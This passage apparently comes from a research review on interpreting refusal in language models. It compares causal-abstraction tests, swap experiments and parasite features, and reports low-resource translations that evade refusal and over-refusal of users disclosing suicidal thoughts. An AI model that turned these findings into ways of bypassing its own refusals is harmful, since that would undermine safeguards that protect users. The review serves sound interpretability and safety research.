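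With k = 1, the swap involves a single direction r̂ of length 1:

x′ = x_base + (r̂·x_source − r̂·x_base) r̂

If the source's component equals the harmless average, this swap gives the same result as Marshall and colleagues' corrected ablation. DAS differs because it takes the target value from a particular input and chooses r̂ by how well the swaps work instead of by subtracting averages.

DAS trains the alignment to pass the test, so a high IIA on the training pairs may result from overfitting, and researchers need to check it on new inputs. They also have to limit which translations they allow, because without a limit almost any algorithm can be made to fit almost any network, as the next section explains.

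Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with a small circuit that computes B₁ and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, with no step for the second pair. We can still define B₂ as "B₁ equals the answer", and with this translation the original three-step description fits exactly. But to set B₁ without disturbing B₂, an experimenter would have to change how the answer depends on the inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the description in a minimal sense but doubt that such a fit explains much. Researchers who study language models mostly allow only linear translations such as rotations.

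### Three accounts of refusal as alignment maps

The following is a reconstruction, which applies these definitions to the three accounts of refusal. The simplest high-level model that mentions a mechanism is a chain of three variables:

request → refusal signal → refuse or answer

The signal is either on or off. The head and direction accounts share this chain but differ in what represents the signal. An account that gives only a disposition does not include the signal.

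| Account | What stands for the signal | Translation needed | Swaps it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | The outputs of the listed heads | None, only a grouping | Exchange all the listed outputs between two prompts |
| Direction | One coordinate of the residual stream at a stated layer and token | A rotation that makes r̂ one of the axes | Exchange that coordinate between two prompts |
| Bare disposition | Nothing, because the model has only inputs and outputs | None | Exchange whole prompts, which tests only predictions of behaviour |

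For heads and directions, four kinds of swap matter. Putting the signal from a harmful request into a harmless one should cause refusal, and putting the signal from a harmless request into a harmful one should prevent it. Swapping the signal between two harmful requests, or between two harmless ones, should change nothing. Researchers should report the first two kinds separately from the last two, because a patch that does nothing will have an IIA of about 50% if half of the swaps are between requests of the same type, but 0% on swaps between opposite types.

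For the test to be informative, the unit must also be much smaller than the entire residual stream at one layer. If we let that whole stream, at every token, stand for the signal, each swap copies the whole computation, so the result always follows the source.

### How existing experiments compare

Two experiments on attention heads come close to this test. Arditi and Obeso's six heads in Llama 2 7B clearly fail it, because swapping in harmless signals did not stop refusal. Tan's eight heads in Gemma 2B did better on prompts from the original template. Swapping in harmless signals stopped refusal, and swapping in harmful ones produced it in one of three cases. Weighting both kinds of swap equally gives an IIA of roughly 67%, though it would be lower on more varied prompts.

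Testing a direction first requires specifying the layers and tokens that carry the signal. "The refusal direction" at every layer and token is hundreds of variables, and token positions do not match across prompts of different lengths. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so they are a convenient place to swap activations between prompts.

The chain also implies that the request affects the refusal decision only through the signal, which statisticians would call a complete mediator. We can test this by comparing the total effect, which is the change in refusal when we switch the whole prompt, with the indirect effect, which is the change when we switch only the signal. If the signal is a complete mediator, the two effects are equal.

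Arditi and colleagues claim in their title that a single direction mediates refusal, but their main tests removed or added the direction and did not compare these effects. Later results suggest that mediation is often incomplete. In Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiments on OLMo-3 7B, a single harm direction carried only a third of the effect on refusal, although the model's refusal direction might carry more. Marshall and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B also imply that some information reached the decision without passing through their vector.

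A bare disposition is the easiest account to state in terms of causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that any behaviour corresponds to a model with inputs connected directly to outputs. If the conditions for refusal list what the network does on every prompt, the description fits perfectly but is useless. A short behavioural rule can be wrong about what a network does, but it can't distinguish between two networks that behave alike and work differently inside.

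Calling the disposition *distributed* adds the claim that no small group of units passes the swap tests. Whether this is true depends on which alignment maps we allow. A signal spread over many heads may fail the tests on every small group of heads but still pass as a single coordinate after a rotation.

### A harder test with two variables

A chain with one signal is a fairly easy description to satisfy, because each successful swap just makes the model do what it did on the source input. The same-or-different network passed a harder test, in which the swap led to an answer that neither input had produced on its own.

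Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal allows a similar test. Suppose one variable holds the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful, a second holds its decision to refuse, and the first influences the second. If we copy the judgement from a bomb request into a cake request, the model should call the cake request harmful and refuse it. If we copy only the decision, the model should refuse but still call the request harmless. If we copy the judgement but hold the decision at its value for the cake request, the model should call the request harmful and answer it anyway, which it does on neither prompt normally. Zhao and colleagues tested the first two predictions by adding directions. It would be a stricter test to swap values instead and include the third prediction.

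### Why removing or adding a direction is a weaker test

A direction can pass both of the usual tests without carrying any information about the request. Suppose a model refuses whenever u + v is above 5.5. The value of u is 5 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, while v is always 1.

| Experiment | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 + 1 = 6, refuses | 0 + 1 = 1, answers |
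| Remove v | 5 + 0 = 5, answers | 0 + 0 = 0, answers |
| Add 5 to v | 5 + 6 = 11, refuses | 0 + 6 = 6, refuses |
| Swap v between the two | 5 + 1 = 6, refuses | 0 + 1 = 1, answers |

Because v has the same value on every request, the network cannot use it to tell requests apart. Removing v stops refusal and adding to it causes refusal, so these two tests make v look necessary and sufficient. Only swapping v's value between requests shows that it doesn't distinguish them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the general point that steering can act on activations that never vary across inputs, and that swapping such activations has no effect.

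A difference-in-means vector has some protection against this, because a quantity that never varies contributes nothing to a difference between averages. Vectors trained to have the right effects when added or removed, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, have less protection, because v would meet those training goals in this example. Either kind of vector could still be a mixture of something like u and something like v.

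Ablation also supports only a very simple description of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues model an ablation experiment with three variables: the input, the output, and whether the experimenter has done the ablation. None of these represents harmfulness or a decision to refuse, so the experiment can show that the network uses what was removed without showing how.

A third weakness is that removal is predicted to stop refusal for every harmful request, and many kinds of damage could do the same. The predicted effect of a swap varies from pair to pair, and for some pairs it is no change, so damage is more likely to show up as a failed prediction.

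Researchers can control the network with an alignment that passes the swaps, but successful control doesn't show that an alignment would pass. Steering experiments are still useful if the goal is only a reliable way to increase refusal. Researchers can then define ω on steering interventions and test those directly. The result describes how to control the network, which may differ from how the network normally produces refusals.

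### Approximate abstraction

Real networks almost never match a short description exactly, so researchers need a way to measure a partial match. In the framework of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, they choose a measure of how similar two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the similarity scores. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each result 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not, then averages the scores.

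Each choice can change the conclusion. Take the small network with its minus signs missing. It outputs "same relation" only when both pairs match, so it is wrong whenever both pairs are mismatched. There are 16 possible inputs of 0s and 1s, so there are 256 combinations of base and source. If we swap B₁ in all of them, the network agrees with the correct description on 192, an IIA of 75%. Despite this fairly high score, the network is wrong on all 64 swaps that should leave two mismatched pairs.

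Other researchers have proposed scoring a description by its largest error over all interventions. The network with the wrong signs fails completely on that measure. Average error is reasonable for comparing two descriptions of ordinary refusals, but a description meant to support a guarantee has to be judged by its largest error. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful description on some inputs, while a rougher one is enough on others.

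The choice of probabilities matters especially for refusal, because if most test prompts are plain requests, an alignment can score well and still fail on disguised ones.

### Mechanism-level abstraction

All the tests so far compare how the two models behave under intervention. Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which also requires each mechanism in the description to correspond to a specific part of the network that performs the same function.

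For deterministic models such as neural networks, they prove that a constructive abstraction meets this standard exactly when its grouping is "simple". A grouping is simple if, for every high-level variable, the network paths that reach its group without passing through the groups for its direct causes contain no unit that stands for another high-level variable.

The same-or-different network passes. The direct causes of C are B₁ and B₂, which h₁ to h₄ represent, and every path from the inputs to the output runs through those four units. If we added a connection from x₁ straight to the output, the grouping would no longer be simple, even if the connection were too weak to change any answer.

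Transformers are full of such connections, because the residual stream carries information past every component. In the chain from request to signal to refusal, the signal is the only direct cause of the outcome. But the logits also depend on the rest of the residual stream, which carries the words of the request and determines what the model says, so some paths from the request to the output bypass the signal. On this reconstruction, neither a direction nor a short list of heads could be a mechanism-level abstraction under the three-variable chain, even if it passed every swap test.

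One remedy is to add a fourth variable for everything else in the residual stream at the same layer. The signal would then determine whether the model refuses, and the new variable would determine what it says. This grouping is simple, since everything the later layers receive comes from one of the two variables. However, the description would not explain the new variable, which would contain nearly all of the network's activity at that layer.

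Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest has a simple grouping. The three-variable chain for refusal could be a counterexample if someone finds a direction that passes all the chain's swaps.

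## Proofs and experiments showing that many descriptions can fit

Even if a description of refusal, such as a direction or a set of heads, passes every swap test, other descriptions may pass the same tests, including some that contradict it. The risk is greatest when researchers allow any alignment map (the translation between activations and the variables of a description), because a complicated map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

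### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The fit is perfect on interchange interventions, so IIA, the share of swaps on which network and description agree, is 100%. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, since every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
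2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate unit for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a model has a large vocabulary, because some tokens may never be the most likely output. But it is plausible for a choice between refusing and answering, since steering experiments have found activations that lead to each.

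The proof builds the map one layer at a time and in effect uses it as a lookup table. It first relabels the activations that actual inputs produce so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. One number is enough because there are only countably many activations to tell apart and uncountably many real numbers. Any coordinate chosen to represent a variable therefore contains enough information to determine its value.

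Swapping that coordinate between two inputs can give a combination that no single input produces. The algorithm determines the correct answer for this combination, and by the third assumption some activation makes the network give that answer. The map sends each such combination to a suitable activation that it has not already used. One is always available because there are only countably many combinations and uncountably many suitable activations.

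An absurd account of refusal shows how much this allows. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests and no others, and consider this description:

- P is 1 if the request has an odd number of letters, and 0 otherwise.
- Q is 1 if the request is harmful and has an even number of letters, or if it is harmless and has an odd number. Otherwise Q is 0.
- The model refuses if P and Q differ.

P and Q always differ for a harmful request and match for a harmless one, so the description predicts every ordinary reply. It also predicts that copying P from a request with an odd number of letters into one with an even number will reverse the decision. Q stays the same because it depends on the request, not on P. If the model meets the assumptions, some map makes this prediction correct, even though the model never counts letters.

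### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model is given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

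The experiment used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, and no model can do it before training. Yet the randomly initialised versions of all four models reached 100% IIA with a non-linear map, which was a reversible neural network.

This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It is possible because a swap lets the map set the activation that the later layers receive. Even a random network gives different outputs for different activations, so a flexible map can learn which activations produce the right name.

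The IIA of linear maps followed the model's abilities more closely. In the 410-million-parameter model, it rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. The most complex non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

Sutter and colleagues had trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both, and the false fit depended on this overlap. When they used separate sets of names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, while the non-linear map still fit the trained model perfectly.

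They found similar problems in a small network trained on the same-or-different task. The variables for the two pairs were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers when using linear maps, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A claim about where the network represents the variables would therefore have depended on the choice of map. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained version of the network.

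One description, in which the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% whichever map Sutter and colleagues tried. They suspect that their maps were too small to fit it. A perfect map can therefore exist without anyone being able to find it, which makes the problem less severe in practice than in theory.

### Control and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still count such a fit as an implementation, because it gives real control. Anyone with the map for the letter-counting description could set P and get the predicted refusal or answer. If causation is only a matter of manipulation, it is hard to say what the description lacks.

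They argue that explanation usually requires more, because people have seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation when the pictures are shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down, whereas a lookup table for shapes and faces would have no entry for arrows.

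They say a description carries over in this way only if the system encodes the variables in "vehicles native to how the system works". The results with separate sets of names support this, because the map for the untrained model had learned about particular names, while the map for the trained model had captured something the model itself used for new names.

This reply lacks an independent test for "native". If we call a variable native because its map carries over to new inputs, we cannot also say that the map carries over because the variable is native. Whether a map carries over also depends on which new inputs we choose. It could work on new names and fail on a new sentence structure, much as Tan's eight heads in Gemma 2B worked on the original template but did not control refusal on more varied prompts.

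### Is it principled to allow only linear maps?

Restricting maps to rotations or other linear functions rules out the lookup table in the proof. This restriction also has some justification in how transformers work, because a component begins, apart from a rescaling step, by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so it can easily read a variable that the stream encodes linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks.

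But most of the evidence for linear variables comes from searches that allowed only linear maps. Such searches can show that a linear map works, but they would miss a variable that needs a non-linear one. This may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B. It gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, yet searches using rotations, which are linear maps, have not found a variable for carrying the one. The model may represent carrying non-linearly, or it may use another method of addition.

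Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations in their language models because linear maps tracked what the models could do. They admit they cannot justify this preference formally and recommend deciding case by case.

For refusal, the restriction to linear maps is a reasonable working assumption. Adding and removing single directions changes refusal on new requests in many models, so the later layers respond to linear changes. This doesn't show that everything relevant to refusal is linear. Researchers can make the assumption less arbitrary by reporting how much IIA improves as they allow more complex maps, and by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

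### A direction that acts through an inactive pathway

Linear maps can mislead even when they copy only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it affects the output but never varies in normal runs.

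For a base input of 2 and a source input of 6, the hidden activations are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). Copying only the first unit or only the second leaves the output at 2, while copying the third changes it to 6, as expected.

We can now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The source has a component of 6/√2 along v and the base has 2/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden activation becomes (4, 2, 2) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Copying the third unit from the source would give the same output, but here that unit still holds 2. The inputs differ along v because of the first unit, which the output ignores, and patching that difference turns on the second unit, which is normally inactive.

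Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. They trained a direction in one MLP sublayer to change the model's preference from the right name to the wrong one. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, but patching the *whole* MLP activation strengthened that preference by 8%.

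The MLP's 3,072 units write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP activation have no effect on the MLP's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest, the effect dropped to 13.5%. This fits the toy example, where removing the ignored part of v leaves only the dormant unit, and patching that unit alone does nothing.

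The same method worked much better in the residual stream, where a direction removed 140.7% of the preference (above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name). After a similar correction, it still removed 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to this illusion, which is reassuring for refusal because most refusal directions come from there.

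### Is the pathway really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction is not unfaithful just because it uses dimensions that later layers ignore. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the argument is that a network may represent a variable along a direction that lies partly in those dimensions, because nothing forces earlier layers to align their representations with the dimensions that later layers use.

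The toy network gives this reply some support. We can describe its hidden layer with v, the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, and the third unit. Multiplying the activation along each by its output weight gives what it contributes in a normal run:

| Direction | Activation along it | Output weight | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | 2/√2 | x |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | −2/√2 | −x |
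| Third unit | x | 1 | x |

In this description, v carries the input to the output just as the third unit does, and a second direction cancels it. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic equally well. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that rotating the hidden layer can swap the two roles.

They argue that real transformers are less ambiguous because such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream that bypasses it. They also find it implausible that so many MLPs contain pairs of directions that happen to cancel. The dispute hardly matters for controlling the output, but it does matter for claiming that this MLP helps choose the name, since patching the whole MLP did not move the choice towards the wrong name.

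### Parasite features

Two unrelated directions can also combine to look like one variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and the other must steer the output. A linear map can join them, so that swapping the group also moves the activation along the steering direction.

They show this with a deliberately silly grammar rule: a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one. Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but it can distinguish men from women, and changing its activations can make it prefer a plural verb. By combining these two facts, the researchers found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the preferred verb.

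Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the activation and then applied an unrestricted linear function to two of the coordinates. They prove that such an invertible linear map exists whenever there is a separating direction and a steering direction, and the groups are compact enough relative to the distances involved. The two directions can be perpendicular and unrelated. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

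The rule about verbs is easy to reject because the model's ordinary output contradicts it. The second case is more worrying because the description is plausible. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a 1, and a model might do the same. With the flexible map, a variable in Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the carried 1, and swapping its value changed the answer by ten in the expected direction.

Two checks suggest that the model was not using this variable. In the first, the researchers moved activations around the plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other, so the inputs did not lie in the regions that produced the matching outputs. The inputs did lie in the matching regions when the researchers tested a genuine case of verb agreement. In the second check, removing the whole plane lowered accuracy on two-digit additions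 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have made up for the loss, so this is good evidence but not conclusive.

### How a parasite could imitate refusal

A toy model shows how a false refusal signal could pass all the swaps in the three-variable chain. Suppose the activation at one site has two coordinates, t and s. The coordinate t is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but later layers don't use it. The coordinate s is always 0 in normal runs. The real signal, r, reaches the output by another route and is 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. The model refuses when s + r is above 0.

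Now choose an invertible linear map with the new coordinates t and 1.5t − s. Swapping the first and keeping the second changes s by 1.5 times the change in t:

| Swap | t | s | r | s + r | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful signal into a harmless request | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | Refuses |
| Harmless signal into a harmful request | −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | Answers |
| Between two harmful requests | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
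| Between two harmless requests | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Answers |

IIA is 100% on each kind of swap, and the description also predicts every ordinary reply. Yet the site plays no part in refusal. Copying t and s together from one request to another changes nothing, because s is 0 in both requests. Removing t and s together also changes nothing.

In an earlier example, adding and removing a direction made a constant quantity look important, and swaps exposed the mistake. Here the swaps give a misleading result, which we can detect by copying the whole activation.

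### Parts with larger effects than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also mainly compares a learned part of an activation with the whole activation. Published results often report that intervening on a learned direction changes the output more than copying the entire activation at the same site. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of distributed alignment search (DAS) is two to three times that of whole-activation patching. Readers may take a larger effect to mean that the method has isolated the variable more cleanly.

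Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when changes are small, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

Their two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let Δ = (1, 0) be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w = (1, 1) be the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ = 1. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

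(w·d)(d·Δ)

The effect is also 1 along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ. Halfway between Δ and w, at about d = (0.924, 0.383), it is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207, which brings the total back to 1. The extra effect occurs because d moves the activation along the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs.

If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w still changes the output by 0.5. The illusion in Makelov and colleagues' network has the same form.

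The training objective can favour such directions because DAS usually uses a loss that keeps rewarding higher probabilities for the expected answer, even when the effect is already exaggerated. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models on 90 tasks at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a film-review sentiment task, the usual loss gave a direction with three times that effect. Changing only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input, removed most of the excess across the models.

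At most sites inside the network, interventions learned with the usual loss had larger effects than patching the whole activation. These included sites where patching the whole activation had no significant effect, so a map of the learned effects could mark places that the information does not normally pass through.

For refusal, the concern applies most to directions trained to have strong effects, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues. A difference in means is computed from activations alone, although Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidates by their effects. The mathematical result is also about swaps, so it does not directly show how much adding or removing a refusal vector exaggerates that vector's role. Reblitz-Richardson's patching results for OLMo-3 7B are easier to interpret because they give the effect of each set of directions as a share of the full patching effect.

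### Two copies joined by OR

Circuits need no alignment map, but several can fit the same behaviour for a simpler reason. Suppose a network copies an input x, either 0 or 1, into two units and joins them with OR:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, y = h₁ OR h₂

The output always equals x. If we keep h₁ and hold h₂ at 0, the output still equals x, so h₁ alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. The same is true of h₂ alone. Neither circuit can be made smaller, and they share no units, so the smallest faithful circuit is not unique.

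Swapping activations between runs reveals more than running each circuit alone. If h₁ is the whole mechanism, copying its value from a run on input 0 into a run on input 1 should change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1 because h₂ is still on. Describing h₁ as the whole mechanism therefore fits three of the four combinations of base and source inputs, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 75%. Treating both units as one variable gives 100%.

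The six heads in Llama 2 7B showed the same lopsided pattern, since they could produce refusal but were not necessary for it.

The number of circuits grows quickly with the number of components. In the earlier simplified model of Gemma 2B, ten heads each add 0.7 to a starting level of 4, and the model refuses above about 6. Any three heads bring the level to 6.1, while two reach only 5.4. There are 120 ways to choose three heads from ten, and each gives a smallest faithful circuit. Two researchers could publish circuits with no heads in common and both be right about what their circuit can do.

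Trained networks can be ambiguous in this way too. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same small network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. There is also less decisive evidence of partial ambiguity in refusal. The sets of components that Siu and colleagues found depended partly on how they broke ties, but some components appeared in every set.

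### Which tests would narrow the choice for refusal?

The experiments on alignment maps used names, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks unrelated to refusal, so they apply to refusal only by analogy. The theorems apply more directly because they cover any network that meets their conditions. Chat models plausibly meet the first two conditions of the theorem on parasite features, since their activations separate harmful from harmless requests and steering can make the models refuse. Researchers would still have to measure whether the two groups of activations are compact enough. Even if they are, the theorem would show only that a false refusal variable is possible, not that any published direction is one.

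Removing parts one at a time is a useful start, but it misses parts that have backups. In the OR network, removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the output always 0. Researchers therefore also need to remove likely backups together.

Copying the whole activation from one run into another helps to separate these cases, provided that researchers copy both ways. At the parasite's site in the toy model, copying has no effect either way. In the OR network, copying h₁ from a run on 1 into a run on 0 changes the output. If a trained refusal direction works at a site where copying the whole activation has no effect either way, the direction has probably created a route that the model does not normally use. A genuine signal can still fail this test if it needs a second signal from elsewhere, so researchers should repeat the test while copying other sites at the same time.

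Testing on new inputs is the best way to catch a map that has memorised its examples. The new inputs should differ from the old ones in ways that matter for the claim. An alignment learned from plain requests for weapons should at least work on requests for other kinds of harm. Someone who claims to have found the general mechanism for refusal should also test disguised requests and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. New inputs are less effective at catching parasites, because a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may separate new ones just as well.

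Some ambiguity would remain after all of these tests. The two units in the OR network are exact copies, so no experiment could show that one of them is the real mechanism. The accurate description includes both units and the OR, even though it is larger than either circuit and predicts the same ordinary outputs.

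## Tests of prediction on new kinds of input

A description that fits one set of prompts may fail on others, as Tan's eight heads did when requests stopped following the original template. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a description to carry over only if the model itself uses the variables in it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested a version of this idea by asking whether knowing how a model gets familiar questions right helps predict when it will get unfamiliar ones wrong.

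### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B on five tasks. In four of them, the model had to pick out the name that a sentence does not repeat, judge whether a price lies between two bounds, give the country of a city, or answer multiple-choice exam questions. In the fifth, the system prompt told the model to pretend to know nothing about the Harry Potter books, and the user asked which book a passage came from. Only this last task resembles refusal, and it does not involve harm.

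For each task, the researchers took a simple causal model from earlier work and used distributed alignment search to find the part of the language model's activations that represents the causal model's key variable. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos or writing the names in Chinese. The language model made more mistakes on the changed prompts, and they tried to predict which answers were wrong.

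The first method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's value from the new input into several inputs that the model answers correctly. If the model computed the variable properly, these swaps should give the outputs that the causal model predicts. The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable on familiar inputs and treats an uncertain reading on a new input as a sign of error.

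They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own output and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Counterfactual simulation | Output confidence | Probe at last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
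| Names, familiar prompts | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.822 |
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Harry Potter, familiar prompts | 0.919 | 0.682 | 0.940 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompts | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% better than that of earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse. The results on the task closest to refusal are mixed. Output confidence did best on longer passages, and counterfactual simulation led on reworded prompts by less than its variation between runs.

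Another limit of counterfactual simulation is that it estimates whether the model's answer is right, rather than whether the model will refuse. It needs the answer to do this, and anyone who has the answer can already see whether it is a refusal. Value probing is closer to what refusal researchers need, because it measures a variable before the model replies.

Predictions generally improved with interchange-intervention accuracy, which measures success on swap tests like those in the previous two sections. But some early-layer representations had high accuracy and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables these representations encode, whether or not its final answer is right. A harmfulness signal could have the same weakness, since some jailbreaks leave it largely in place.

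### Refusals for lack of knowledge

If all refusals share one direction, a classifier trained on one kind of refusal should detect another. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in each set asks about something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented person. Another makes a similar request about a real, sensitive target. The other two are controls, in which small edits make these requests answerable.

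They used a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. In all six, the directions for the two kinds were fairly similar, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The classifiers, however, transferred well only one way:

| Trained on | Accuracy on safety refusals | Accuracy on knowledge refusals |
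|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 82–86% | 80–86% |
| Knowledge refusals | 58–63% | 95–96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the direction account held from safety to knowledge but largely failed from knowledge to safety. The cosine similarity between the two directions could not show this difference, because it is the same whichever direction comes first.

Son and colleagues infer that the classifier trained on knowledge refusals relies on a more specific signal, which might be as simple as an unfamiliar name. Another possible explanation is that the classifier ranks safety prompts correctly but puts the cut-off between refusing and answering in the wrong place. Reporting AUCs for the transfer would distinguish these explanations. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because the same asymmetry appeared in two newer models and in a matched set derived from *XSTest*.

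The test was also easier than real prediction because Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. This removed the borderline requests where prediction would be most useful.

The signals for the two kinds of refusal separate clearly only in the last layers. One proposed explanation is that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This would fit the finding that category-specific directions in Gemma changed the wording of refusals more than their number.

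### Requests in other languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by the amount of training text available. With plain translations, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the top tier and more than 70% in the lower two. Earlier research had found that refusal directions taken from English also control refusal in other languages, so one might have expected a model that refuses a request in English to refuse its translation.

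The direction itself did carry over, but many of the translated requests barely activated it. Ifebi and colleagues measured the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the main refusal direction:

| Model | Gap in English | Average gap in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

In the lowest tier, the gap was close to zero in all three models. The direction account passes one test, since refusal tends to be rare where the reading is nearly the same for harmful and harmless requests. But the account can't predict from English which other languages will activate the direction, so someone has to run the model on those languages and measure it. A circuit that included the steps before the direction might allow such predictions, if those steps were the same across languages.

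In the third tier, Ifebi and colleagues could usually still train a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC of at least 0.85. They conclude that the models recognise the harm but do not pass enough of the signal to the refusal direction. But the probes show only that the information is present. Researchers could test this explanation by raising the activation along the refusal direction to its English level and checking whether refusal returns.

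The failure rates may also overstate the danger, because the study counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a failure, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Someone who tells a chat model about suicidal thoughts is usually looking for support, so refusing to engage can be a safety failure. *Risk and Refusal* tests whether the mechanism for refusing harmful requests also produces these refusals. The researchers built refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and applied them to posts from three social-media datasets.

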